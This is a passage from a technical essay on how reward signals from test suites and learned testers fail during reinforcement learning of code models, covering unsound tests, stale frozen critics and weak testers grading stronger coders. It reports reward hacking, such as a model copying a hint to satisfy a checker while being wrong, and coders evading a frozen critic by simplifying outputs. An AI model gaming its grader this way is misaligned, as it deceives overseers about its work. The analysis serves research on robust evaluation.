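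A pass rate also stops at 100%. The reward models in these experiments can always give a higher score, so the policy can keep gaining reward by moving further from its starting point. If a policy initially passes a stored suite with probability p, it can reach a perfect score at a KL distance of −ln p by keeping only its passing programs. This distance is 0.5 for p = 0.6 and 6.9 for p = 0.001. Moving further brings no more reward on that task, although training on other tasks may still shift the policy. A pass rate below 100% is an imperfect guide, since *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that a program's pass rate does not reliably reflect progress toward a fully correct program.

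A correct program passes every sound test, so a wrong program can at most tie with it. A reward model, however, may score some wrong answers higher than any correct one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-N selection can keep improving as long as correct answers dominate the highest scores.

A made-up example shows how this affects the shape of the curve. Suppose 30% of a policy's programs for a task are correct, 1% share a misreading of the task, and 69% have crude bugs that fail most of a stored suite. One test is unsound because it contains the same misreading. Correct programs fail only that test, and misread programs pass everything. Best-of-N then returns a correct program only if the sample contains at least one correct program and no misread ones, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.69ᴺ. Without the unsound test,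 correct and misread programs tie, best-of-N picks among them at random, and the probability becomes (30/31)(1 − 0.69ᴺ).

| Programs sampled (N) | Correct, with the unsound test | Correct, sound tests only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 88% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 97% |

The unsound test produces a peak like the one Gao and colleagues found. With only sound tests, accuracy rises and levels off below 100%, because the suite still doesn't catch the misreading.

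The peak also depends on the misreading being rare. If the misreading made up 20% of the programs and the other 80% were correct, accuracy would fall as soon as N increased. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same contrast in a calculation with two faulty proxies that have the same maximum error. When the proxy overrates rare, poor answers, best-of-N first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then eventually lowers it toward 0.10. When the proxy overrates an already common answer, the true reward falls from the start.

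Even with sound tests, extra sampling can do more harm than good if wrong answers are harmful enough. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had models write up to 200 programs per task until one passed a human-written test suite. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, largely because of tasks with poor tests. The rate can rise even if accuracy doesn't fall on any task, because models tend to pass early on tasks they can solve, so later passes come more often from tasks where correct programs are rare. When the harm from accepting a wrong program was large enough relative to the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was zero.

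### How training can reduce accuracy with sound tests

Rad and colleagues also tested their prediction about J, the pass rate of correct programs minus that of wrong ones, by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Held-out accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, accuracy can rise and then fall only if J changes sign during training. Sound tests prevent that change because they keep J from dropping below zero.

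That prediction doesn't cover wrong programs in a blind spot, which get the same reward as correct ones. Rad and colleagues show that, among types of answer with equal reward, GRPO's average update eventually favours the one that was most common at the start, whereas simple reweighting would preserve their proportions. Suppose a single shortcut makes up 30% of a policy's programs, two correct solutions make up 25% each, and the remaining 20% fail. Correct programs are more common overall, but the shortcut is more common than either correct solution, so the theory predicts that the shortcut will eventually dominate. Real runs may stop long before that, and the effect weakens as groups become saturated.

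Shared weights are another source of pressure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from one third to two thirds, the correct share drops from 40% to 30%. In general, with ṗ and q̇ for the rates of change, accuracy falls whenever

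p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ

Two effects can make q grow. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is that wrong answers that pass contribute more to the direction of learning as their share of passing answers rises. The second is leakage, in which a change in the weights that favors correct answers over failing ones favors wrong answers that pass even more. Leakage can also work in the opposite direction and cancel hack bias. In a small simulation, accuracy rose when wrong answers initially made up 10% of passing answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

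Moya and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy with a real language model. A 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts, and 40% answers that it rejects. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the checker never rejects a correct answer. However, the hint made copying it an unusually easy way to pass, and most programming tasks have no such shortcut.

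This kind of failure cannot be detected from the training log alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the rewards, sampled answers and model weights would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. A KL penalty adds no information about which answers are correct, so it cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Finding the peak of an overoptimization curve therefore requires labels from a more trusted source. In the digit task, checking a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct training raised accuracy to 95.2%.

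Checking the grader before training may also help. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, 2026) trained models against seven kinds of flawed verifier while an exact verifier scored every output. An audit of each flawed verifier's errors, combined with a short pilot run to measure how often the reward saturated, predicted which kind of failure would follow. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome in their experiments, so the audit probably has to examine more than the error rate.

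## Code policies trained on frozen test generators: ATGen and RLAC

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) and *RLAC* both train code policies on tests from frozen language models. *ATGEN* trains the same coder on tests from three frozen testers of different quality. *RLAC* compares a frozen tester with one that keeps learning and tracks how often each finds an error, which comes closer to measuring staleness.

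### How ATGen trains its tester

Li and colleagues point out that training a tester on a stored collection of faulty programs never requires it to find bugs subtler than those in the collection. They call this limit a "fixed-difficulty ceiling" and expect it to matter more as code models improve. Their main example is UTGen, a tester from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* by Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. By imitating stored examples, UTGen learns to write both an input that exposes a bug and the correct output for that input.

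Staleness differs from the ceiling in that it sets in after the tester's training has ended, while the coder is still learning. The two are connected, though, because once the coder stops making crude bugs, its remaining bugs may be subtler than any the tester was trained on.

ATGen learns by trial and error, using GRPO. The tester reads a task and a faulty program, then writes one test. Its reward has three equally weighted parts:

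- The expected output agrees with a reference solution.
- The faulty program fails the test. This part counts only if the expected output is correct.
- The response follows the required format.

A correct test that misses the bug therefore still gets two of the three parts, while a test with a wrong expected output gets only the part for format.

To raise the difficulty during training, Li and colleagues search for wrong programs that the current tester misses. After the tester has written a test, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, writes several programs given only the task. The trainer looks for one that passes the new test but fails a human-written suite, and replaces the old faulty program in the training data with it. Training a code policy with reinforcement learning also selects for wrong programs that pass the tests, as a side effect, but here the tester then trains on those programs.

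The search has two modes. In unconditional mode, the trainer looks for a new program for every training example. In adaptive mode, it does so only when the tester has already caught the existing bug, which saves computation. Suitable programs are hard to find. They made up 17.1% of the total with up to ten attempts per search and 23.7% with up to thirty.

Asking GPT-4o-mini directly for a program with a hidden flaw would be cheaper, but the flaws tend to be artificial. Testers trained on such programs in adaptive mode caught 32.71% of the bugs in the test set, compared with 36.22% for testers trained on programs with naturally occurring flaws.

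ATGen describes a code generator that keeps producing harder bugs, but the bugs come from GPT-4o-mini, which is never trained. Only the filter on its output changes, so the tester only gets bugs that GPT-4o-mini would have written anyway.

### What the training improved

Li and colleagues measured each tester on 911 faulty programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini. They report the share of tests with a correct expected output, which is the 1 − e defined earlier, and the "attack rate", which is the catch rate c averaged over the faulty programs. The last column below divides the second figure by the first to give the share of correct tests that expose the bug.

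| Tester (7 billion parameters) | Correct output (1 − e) | Catch rate (c) | Correct tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 26.56% | 14.37% | 54% |
| UTGen | 31.83% | 16.24% | 51% |
| ATGen without the search | 71.56% | 34.02% | 48% |
| ATGen, adaptive mode | 74.42% | 36.99% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs raised the catch rate by almost 20 points, and the search for harder programs added another 3, or about 27 of the 911 programs. The standard error for a rate of this size is 1.6 points, but the comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests because both testers faced the same programs. With a 3-billion-parameter tester, the adaptive search added only 1 point and the unconditional search about 2.4.

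Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting outputs correctly. The share of correct tests that expose the bug was no higher after training than before. The tester may still have learned something about finding bugs, because a tester that can predict more outputs also writes correct tests for harder tasks, where bugs may be harder to expose.

If the fixed set of bugs had imposed a ceiling, the search should have helped most with difficult bugs. Li and colleagues divided the test set into equal thirds by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught each bug. The search raised the catch rate by 3.3 points on the easiest third, 3.0 on the middle third and 2.6 on the hardest. The hardest third had the largest gain relative to its earlier rate, but that gain comes from about eight programs. The experiment cannot show what happens as code models become more capable, because one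 model wrote all the bugs.

A side experiment matters more for anyone who plans to use such a tester as a grader. Prasad and colleagues had found that unusual inputs expose more bugs, but that models have more trouble predicting the correct outputs for them. Li and colleagues trained versions of their tester with different rewards, without the search. They rewarded one version for exposing the bug even when its expected output was wrong, and another only for a correct test that exposed the bug. Both ended with a catch rate of about 30%, although 55% of the first tester's outputs were wrong, compared with 32% of the second's.

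The ranking changes if the trainer has a reference solution and can correct the outputs. When Li and colleagues substituted the correct outputs, the first tester's inputs exposed the bug 62.56% of the time and the second tester's 47.53%. A tester that looks unreliable on its own may therefore be the better choice when a reference solution is available.

ATGen's tests were also useful for choosing among programs a model had already written. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, selecting with ten ATGen tests reached 35.00% accuracy, compared with 30.67% for UTGen and 38.33% for human-written tests. More tests brought no further gain. Li and colleagues think this is because the tester has learned to write a single decisive test. That would also make its tests highly correlated, and with a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tests cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many it writes.

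### One coder, three frozen testers

Li and colleagues then trained a coder, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using three of the testers as alternative sources of reward: the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UTGen and adaptive ATGen. The coder's final accuracy on both APPS and Codeforces, a set of competition problems, was highest when the reward came from ATGen.

All three testers, including ATGen, were frozen during this training. The experiment therefore compares good and bad frozen testers, and does not include one that is updated as the coder improves.

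The training curves seem at first to show a tester running out of useful tests. With the untrained tester, the coder's total reward quickly levelled off near 0.7, while with ATGen it rose higher and kept rising. The total is the average of three rewards, for format, the number of required tags, and the pass rate on generated tests. According to Li and colleagues, the coder soon earned the full 1.0 for format and tags but stopped improving on the pass rate because the tests were not effective enough to provide a useful signal.

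If the three parts have equal weight and the pass rate runs from 0 to 1, the pass rate at the plateau was

3 × 0.7 − 1 − 1 = 0.1

The result is sensitive to the exact height of the plateau. A total of 0.67 would mean a pass rate of about 0.01, and 0.73 would mean 0.19. But anywhere in this range, most programs were failing most tests. Saturated tests or tests that are too easy would produce high pass rates, so the plateau needs another explanation.

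Many of the untrained tester's tests are unsound. About 73% of its expected outputs were wrong in the earlier evaluation, so a correct program would pass only about 27% of its tests. If the rates measured on GPT-4o-mini's bugs also hold for the coder's programs, and a wrong program never matches a wrong expected output, then a wrong program fails only the tests with wrong expected outputs and the tests that correctly expose its bug. It passes the remaining 1 − e − c. These pass rates are enough to calculate the total reward for a coder whose programs are all wrong and for one whose programs are all correct.

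| Source of reward | Tests passed by a wrong program | Tests passed by a correct program | Total reward, all programs wrong | Total reward, all programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tester | 12% | 27% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| UTGen | 16% | 32% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| ATGen, adaptive | 37% | 74% | 0.79 | 0.91 |

With the untrained tester, a useless coder and a perfect one differ by only 0.05. By this calculation, a coder that is still wrong most of the time would produce a curve that settles near 0.7, and even rapid learning would hardly show in it. The calculation also predicts that ATGen's curve would be higher than the others from the start, before the coder had learned anything from its tests.

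The flatness may also reflect slow learning. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, training time is inversely proportional to J, the pass rate of correct programs minus that of wrong ones. With the untrained tester, J is 0.14, so the coder would need about seven times as many steps as with perfect tests. With ATGen, J is 0.37, and it would need under three times as many. The comparison with the untrained tester covers only the first 50 steps, which would be equivalent to about seven steps with perfect tests.

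J is even smaller if wrong programs sometimes pass unsound tests. With the untrained tester, a wrong program that passed one in five of the unsound tests would earn slightly more reward than a correct program. With ATGen, the average wrong program would earn less than a correct one even if it passed every unsound test, because c is larger than e.

This explanation fails if the trainer corrected the expected outputs before scoring the programs. Li and colleagues do not report whether they did, but they present the method as a way to train coders where true tests are unavailable, which suggests that they used the outputs as written. The curves also suggest this. With corrected outputs, a tester that catches more bugs would give the same coder less reward, yet the coder earned more from ATGen. Tests with corrected outputs would also have had to expose about 90% of the coder's errors to keep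 the pass rate at 0.1, whereas the best ATGen variant exposed 63% of GPT-4o-mini's. This last comparison is only suggestive, because a 3-billion-parameter coder makes cruder mistakes.

UTGen's curve is ambiguous in the same way. After the first 50 steps, the pass rate on its tests stayed low without a clear upward trend, which Li and colleagues attribute to the tests' lack of quality and diversity. In the earlier evaluation, 68% of UTGen's expected outputs were wrong.

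None of the three curves measures staleness. Both weaker testers were poor from the first step. ATGen's rising pass rate shows that the coder was still gaining reward, but the coder in the reweighting example also gains reward while the catch rate collapses.

### How RLAC's critic finds a failing test

A program is correct only if it gives the right output for every valid input. With P for the program and R for a correct one, P is correct exactly when

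min over x of 1[P(x) = R(x)] = 1

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. A single input on which they differ is enough to make the minimum zero. Nobody can run every input, so the critic in *RLAC* searches for the one most likely to expose a failure. The coder learns to raise its pass rate on these inputs and the critic learns to lower it. An ideal critic would have a catch rate of 1 for every wrong program and could never go stale. A real critic can only approximate this.

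The critic proposes only an input, and a validator gets the expected output from a reference solution. This avoids the errors in predicting outputs that dominated the untrained tester's results in ATGen. An input also counts against the critic if the reference solution cannot handle it.

For each problem, the coder writes eight programs and the critic proposes two inputs per program. Training uses direct preference optimization. The coder's preference pairs favor a program that passes both checks over one that fails either. The critic's pairs favor an input that exposes a failure over one that is invalid or that the program handles correctly.

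An example from the paper shows what the critic learns. The task is to manage a drawing canvas, and one operation must resize it and fill any new area with empty pixels. The coder's program instead returns a blank canvas of the new size, losing the existing picture. Before training, the critic proposed a test that resized an empty canvas, which the faulty program handles correctly. After training, it proposed enlarging a two-by-two canvas of filled pixels to three by three, which exposes the error.

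The validator relies on reference solutions that can be wrong. The training problems came without any, so RLAC used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write them and kept those that passed the dataset's existing tests, some of which are wrong. One of the coders in the experiments began as the same model. If the coder and the reference misread a problem in the same way, no test input can reveal the mistake. Training that coder again with references written by GPT-4o gave almost the same average score, 56.5 instead of 56.6, so shared mistakes probably did not matter much here.

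The table gives average scores across code benchmarks. AceCoder-Rule trains on a stored suite of generated tests with an all-or-nothing reward, and AceCoder-RM uses a frozen reward model.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCoder-RM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC used 2,000 problems, about 9% of the 22,000 available to the other methods. It ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule. It outscored the stored suite by 0.9 points for one model and 0.7 for the other, but the stored suite did better on some individual benchmarks, including the full BigCodeBench set with plain-language instructions. The methods also used different learning algorithms, so the critic may not account for the whole difference.

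With the frozen reward model, the Instruct model's HumanEval score fell from 91.5 to 89.0. RLAC attributes the drop to the coder drifting away from the programs the reward model was trained on. That would be staleness. But noisy tests had shaped the reward model's training data, so it may have been poor from the start, which could produce the same final score.

### A frozen critic beside one that keeps learning

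*RLAC* also reports a run in which the critic's weights stayed fixed while the coder trained. Over three rounds of training, the frozen critic's detection rate, the share of its proposed tests that expose a real error, fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. The rate stayed above 39% when the critic kept learning. *Code-A1* contains a comparable experiment.

The fall is consistent with staleness, but it could also occur because the coder writes fewer wrong programs. A test of a correct program cannot expose an error. If the detection rate covers tests of all programs, as its definition suggests, it equals the share of programs that are wrong multiplied by c̄ₜ, the average catch rate on wrong programs. Suppose 60% of the programs are wrong at first and the critic exposes 70.5% of them. The detection rate is then 42.3%. If the coder improves until only 48% are wrong, the rate drops to 33.8%, even if the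 critic still exposes 70.5% of the wrong programs.

Such a large improvement in three rounds seems unlikely because HumanEval accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, although the training problems were harder and left more room for progress. The learning critic kept finding errors in over 39% of its tests while the coder improved, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because that critic was improving too. Running the frozen critic again on wrong programs saved from the first round would distinguish between the two explanations.

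The team's inspection of the tests supports staleness as the explanation. The frozen critic's proposed tests had become minor variations of earlier ones, and the coder avoided detection by simplifying or reducing its outputs instead of fixing its bugs. The critic read every new program before proposing a test, but in this run that apparently did not make up for its fixed weights.

The effect on the coder was small. HumanEval accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the learning one. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these are gains of one and three problems. The paper reports no repeated runs for code. Training the full system with GPT-4o's reference solutions also gave 92.1%, so changing the reference solutions moved the score as much as freezing the critic did. The difference in detection rates is therefore better evidence than the difference in accuracy.

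A parallel experiment on writing biographies produced a clearer difference. In that experiment, the critic picks a claim that is likely to be false, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter writer | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
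| Learning critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The writer trained with the frozen critic reached a slightly higher share of correct facts by stating fewer facts, both correct and incorrect. With the learning critic, the number of correct facts rose. The gap of almost four correct facts is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.31 across three runs of the full system. The share of challenges that the writer survived quickly rose to about 0.81 with the frozen critic, compared with about 0.6 with the learning critic by round 16.

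A model writing a biography can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. A code model is less able to avoid errors by omission, because a program that leaves out part of the task fails any test that covers that part. The biography results therefore support the general idea that a policy adapts to a frozen critic, but the effect may differ in size for code.

Updating the critic lowers accuracy at first. In biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the critic still flagged minor or imaginary errors. It later reached 0.889. Updating also depends on accurate verdicts from the validator. When the team replaced those verdicts with random ones, the 4-billion-parameter writer finished at 0.607, slightly worse than with no training.

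### A stronger suite that stays fixed

A trainer can also strengthen the grader before training starts and then leave it fixed. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) generates difficult tests for competition-style problems, because a wrong program that looks correct may fail only on carefully chosen edge cases. A language model that cannot write a very large valid input directly can often write a short program that generates one. The resulting tests are stored as a suite called HardTests.

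*HARDTESTGEN* reports that its tests improve precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, by 11.22 percentage points over existing tests. It also reports that models generate better code after training with these tests, both with reinforcement learning and with rejection sampling, in which a model trains only on its own programs that pass.

The reweighting example illustrates what such a gain could do. Its stored suite let through 90% of the programs with bug B, and accuracy stopped at 66.7%. With an 11-point gain in precision, the suite would let through only 47% of those programs, and accuracy would stop at about 78%. The policy would end up better, but the suite would still catch none of its remaining errors.

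Real gains may be much smaller, as Zhang's comparison of weak and strong test suites for MBPP suggests. A stronger suite helps to the extent that the policy makes errors that only the stronger suite catches and can learn to write correct programs instead. HardTests' precision figure comes from code that models had already written, so we can't use it to determine how many errors the suite would catch after a policy had trained on it for several hundred steps.

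## Weaker testers facing stronger coders

A frozen tester's skill stays fixed while training makes the policy a better programmer. The tester can still grade the policy late in training if exposing a mistake is much easier than avoiding one. If the two are about equally hard, a policy that becomes more skilled than its tester will start to make mistakes that the tester cannot expose.

### One failing input, if the tester can find it

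A tester might be able to grade a program it could never write, because it needs only one failing input to prove the program wrong. It can choose a small input and work out the correct answer with a slow algorithm. For example, to test a program that finds the shortest route through a set of cities, it can make a map of four cities and compare every possible route.

The hard part is finding an input that makes the program fail. If a program fails on one valid input in 10,000, a thousand random inputs have a 9.5% chance of exposing it. To do better than random testing, the tester has to work out what the coder overlooked, which may take as much understanding as solving the task. Without a reference solution, it must also predict the correct output, which is harder for unusual inputs.

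### Solving problems and breaking wrong solutions

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured bug-finding with REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming competition site. A model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes a script that prints a test input. It succeeds if the input is valid and the wrong program's output differs from the official solution's, so the model never has to state the correct output. The best of five models, OpenAI's o3-mini, found such an input for 8.6% of the programs, though its competition rating suggests that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems.

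The gap is probably exaggerated. The 48.7% is estimated from ratings, since the models did not attempt the problems. Sinha and colleagues also chose incorrect programs that were hard to break, giving priority to submissions that had passed all of the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them. They removed 58 programs that random inputs could expose within a minute. The comparison is therefore between ordinary problems and unusually well-hidden errors. But errors that remain after long training against a tester have also survived many tests, so this selection is suitable for studying staleness.

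*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, a benchmark with a broader sample of 500 Codeforces problems and 200 wrong submissions for each. In one of its two tasks, a model is given a wrong program and writes one input to expose it, again without an expected output. Two expert programmers who tried 20 of the problems succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for Qwen3-32B, the best of 19 models.

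Yang and colleagues also sorted the wrong programs into easy, medium and hard groups by how many official tests each passed before failing. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.7% of the easy programs, 42.5% of the medium and 33.2% of the hard, while the experts' rate fell only from 95.0% to 91.8%. If a policy's errors shifted from the easy group to the hard one, Qwen3-32B's catch rate would fall by about 20 points even though the tester had not changed.

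Both sets of scores are old. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) still cites REFUTE's original figures, but newer models find bugs much more often. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) let models run code and revise their inputs over several rounds. The targets were programs that passed an existing benchmark's tests but failed the official ones. DeepSeek V3.2 found failing inputs for 64.8% of them. Qwen3-32B managed only 23.6%, well below its 43.8% on TestCase-Eval, even though it had tools and more attempts. The set-ups differ in other ways, but errors that one test suite has already missed do seem harder to expose.

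*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested six recent coding agents on whole applications. The agents received detailed specifications of command-line programs, with a median length of more than 5,000 words. They wrote a test suite for each program and, in a separate run, the program itself. The benchmark scored the test suites on mutants, which are versions of a program that each break a single requirement. The best suites, from Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the mutants.

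The table compares coding and bug-finding on the three benchmarks that report both.

| Benchmark | Model | Coding | Bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% (estimated) | 4.6% |
| REFUTE | DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% (estimated) | 5.8% |
| REFUTE | o3-mini | 48.7% (estimated) | 8.6% |
| CodeHacker | DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| CodeHacker | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76.5% | 35.7% |
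| CodeHacker | GPT-5-Mini | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| CodeHacker | DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| TestSuiteBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 19.3% |
| TestSuiteBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 37.7% |
| TestSuiteBench | Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 55.5% |
| TestSuiteBench | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 50.1% |

The size of each gap means little, because the two columns measure different things. In TestSuiteBench, the coding score is the share of reference tests that the agent's program passes, and many of those tests cover basic behaviour. The mutants have deliberately narrow faults, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. In REFUTE and CodeHacker, the wrong programs had already passed many tests.

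Comparisons between models on the same benchmark are more informative. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solve almost the same share of problems, but their bug-finding rates differ by 16 percentage points. In REFUTE, o3-mini is expected to solve about seven times as many problems as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet it broke fewer than twice as many programs. Bug-finding usually improves with coding ability, but not in proportion. These results give little support to the hope that a tester can easily find the errors of a much stronger coder.

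### From wrong outputs to missing inputs

Small testers often fail because they cannot predict the correct output. In the ATGen experiments, nearly all of the gain from training a 7-billion-parameter tester came from better output prediction. Correct outputs are harder to predict on harder tasks. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) reports that slightly fewer of its generated tests had correct outputs on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, than on the easier APPS.

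Stronger testers have largely overcome this problem and fail mainly in their choice of inputs. In TestSuiteBench, 94.4% of the tests from GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the reference program. When Egashira and colleagues let Sol run that program while writing its tests, agreement rose to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. One specification required a search command to accept several files, but Sol only tested the command with one, so it missed a mutant that ignored every file after the first. A reference solution cannot fix such an omission, so it is likely to help a strong tester less than a weak one.

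REFUTE's models did not choose much better inputs when they were given the correct solution. With the official solution in its prompt, o3-mini broke 30 programs instead of 28. Using the solution in an automated search worked better. Sinha and colleagues had models write a generator of random inputs, then ran the wrong program and the official solution on those inputs until their outputs differed. With this method, DeepSeek-V3 broke 15.1% of the programs, more than the 10.8% of problems it was expected to solve.

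Without the official solution, DeepSeek-V3 had to write its own slow but simple solution for comparison, and its success rate was 4.0%. Across the models, about 30% of searches ended in a false alarm because the simple solution the model wrote was wrong. A weak tester can therefore be useful against a stronger coder if it only has to suggest where to search and a trusted program supplies the answers.

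### Several coders, the same testers

Few studies have graded several coders with the same set of testers. The closest is *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents CodeRM-8B, a tester trained to imitate tests from Llama3.1-70B. Each of four coders wrote 100 programs per problem, and the study selected the program that passed the most of 100 generated tests. The table gives results on HumanEval+. The last two columns show how much of each coder's error rate the selection removed.

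| Coder | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, CodeRM-8B tests | Errors removed, CodeRM-8B | Errors removed, Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 72.0% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 78.0% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama3-70B | 73.7% | 78.7% | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 86.4% | 20% | 15% |

Even the small tester improved the larger coders, but both testers removed about twice as large a share of the weakest coder's errors as of the two strongest coders' errors. Adding tests also helped the weaker coder more. With GPT-4o as the tester and 200 programs per problem, it raised accuracy by 11% for Llama3-8B and 5% for Llama3-70B.

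A falling catch rate is only one possible explanation for this. If all 100 programs for a problem are wrong, no test can select a correct one, and a strong coder's remaining errors may be concentrated in such problems. On the much harder LiveCodeBench, the strongest coder gained the most. Tests raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 4.4 points and Llama3-8B's by at most 3.2, perhaps because the weaker coder seldom wrote a correct program to select.

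A comparison between different coders could also completely miss the drop in a tester's catch rate that comes from training one policy against it. None of these four coders was trained on rewards from CodeRM-8B or Llama3.1-70B, so nothing had pushed their errors toward the bugs those testers miss. In the earlier reweighting example, the tester catches only 10.5% of the policy's wrong programs once the policy reaches 71% accuracy. It would catch 66.7% of the wrong programs from another coder with the same accuracy but the original mix of bugs.

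Using a larger coder to stand in for a trained policy could overstate how much the tester's ability to catch wrong programs declines. A larger coder from another model family may make subtler mistakes from the start, whereas a policy in training may keep making much the same kinds of mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize a reward model sooner than a smaller one. To measure how much of the decline comes from training against the tester, one could run the same frozen tester on wrong programs from a trained policy and from an equally accurate coder without that training.

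### More computation and sight of the program

A tester with frozen weights can still improve if it uses more computation on each test. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 23.8% of CodeHacker's targets with reasoning turned off and 64.8% with it on. In TestSuiteBench, raising Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting tested increased the share of mutants it caught from 31.3% to 46.5%, at about five times the cost. A trainer could start with cheap tests and pay for more reasoning as the policy's errors become subtler. This would quickly become expensive, because reinforcement learning needs tests for thousands of tasks.

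Seeing the program helps only if the tester can recognise the mistake. In TestCase-Eval's other task, the tester sees only the problem and writes inputs to run on all the wrong programs. One input from the human experts exposed 56.2% of them on average, and the experts reached 93.3% when they could read the program. But 16 of the 19 models did worse when they could read it. Qwen3-32B, for example, exposed 50.8% without seeing the program and 43.8% with it. The task that shows the program used a selected subset of the programs, which may have been harder, but the experts faced the same change.

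Showing the tester the program is also risky when the tester has to supply the expected output. Liang and colleagues point out that a test copied from an implementation can preserve its bug. For example, if a function should leave its input list unchanged but sorts it in place, a test based on that code may treat the altered list as correct.

### The limits of adding tests

More tests compensate for a low catch rate as long as it is above zero. If each test independently catches a wrong program P with probability c(P), the program escapes K tests with probability

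(1 − c(P))ᴷ

At a catch rate of 0.1 per test, 44 tests catch a wrong program 99% of the time. At 0.001, the same result takes 4,603 tests, and at zero, no number of tests will catch the program. As the tester writes more tests, the share of wrong programs that pass every test falls towards the share whose catch rate is zero, but no lower. Sampling more randomly may produce more varied inputs, but it won't help if the tests are based on a wrong reading of the requirement and never include the case that would expose the bug.

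TestCase-Eval shows how quickly returns from extra test inputs can diminish. One input from GPT-4.1 exposed 45.3% of the wrong programs, five exposed 67.5%, ten exposed 74.1% and twenty exposed 80.0%. If every wrong program were equally easy to catch, five independent inputs would have exposed 95%. From the tenth input to the twentieth, each one caught on average about 2.6% of the programs that had survived until then. The tester hadn't changed, but the easily caught programs were gone. Training a code model removes such programs in much the same way, except that it can also produce new ones.

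*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) argues that, for any fixed collection of wrong programs, tests beyond a certain number add no information about the collection's error patterns. A suite large enough for the code model's early errors may therefore lack the inputs needed for its later ones.

Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding tests also causes more correct programs to fail. If 10% of tests are unsound and the errors are independent, a correct program's chance of passing them all falls from 59% with five tests to 1% with 44. Scoring programs by how many tests they pass avoids this problem. *ACES* (2026) notes that even a test with a wrong expected output can help rank programs if correct programs are more likely to pass it than wrong ones.

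But counting passes can hide a tester's blind spots. Ma and colleagues compared the verdict of a single CodeRM-8B test with that of 100 combined. Combining the tests reduced the share of correct programs rejected from 38.6% to 22.7%, but it raised the share of wrong programs accepted from 11.2% to 16.5%. Majority voting would explain both changes, because it averages out the tester's occasional mistakes but not its consistent ones. For example, a wrong program that passes 70% of the tests has a 30% chance of failing any one of them, but it will almost always pass more than half of 100 and be accepted.

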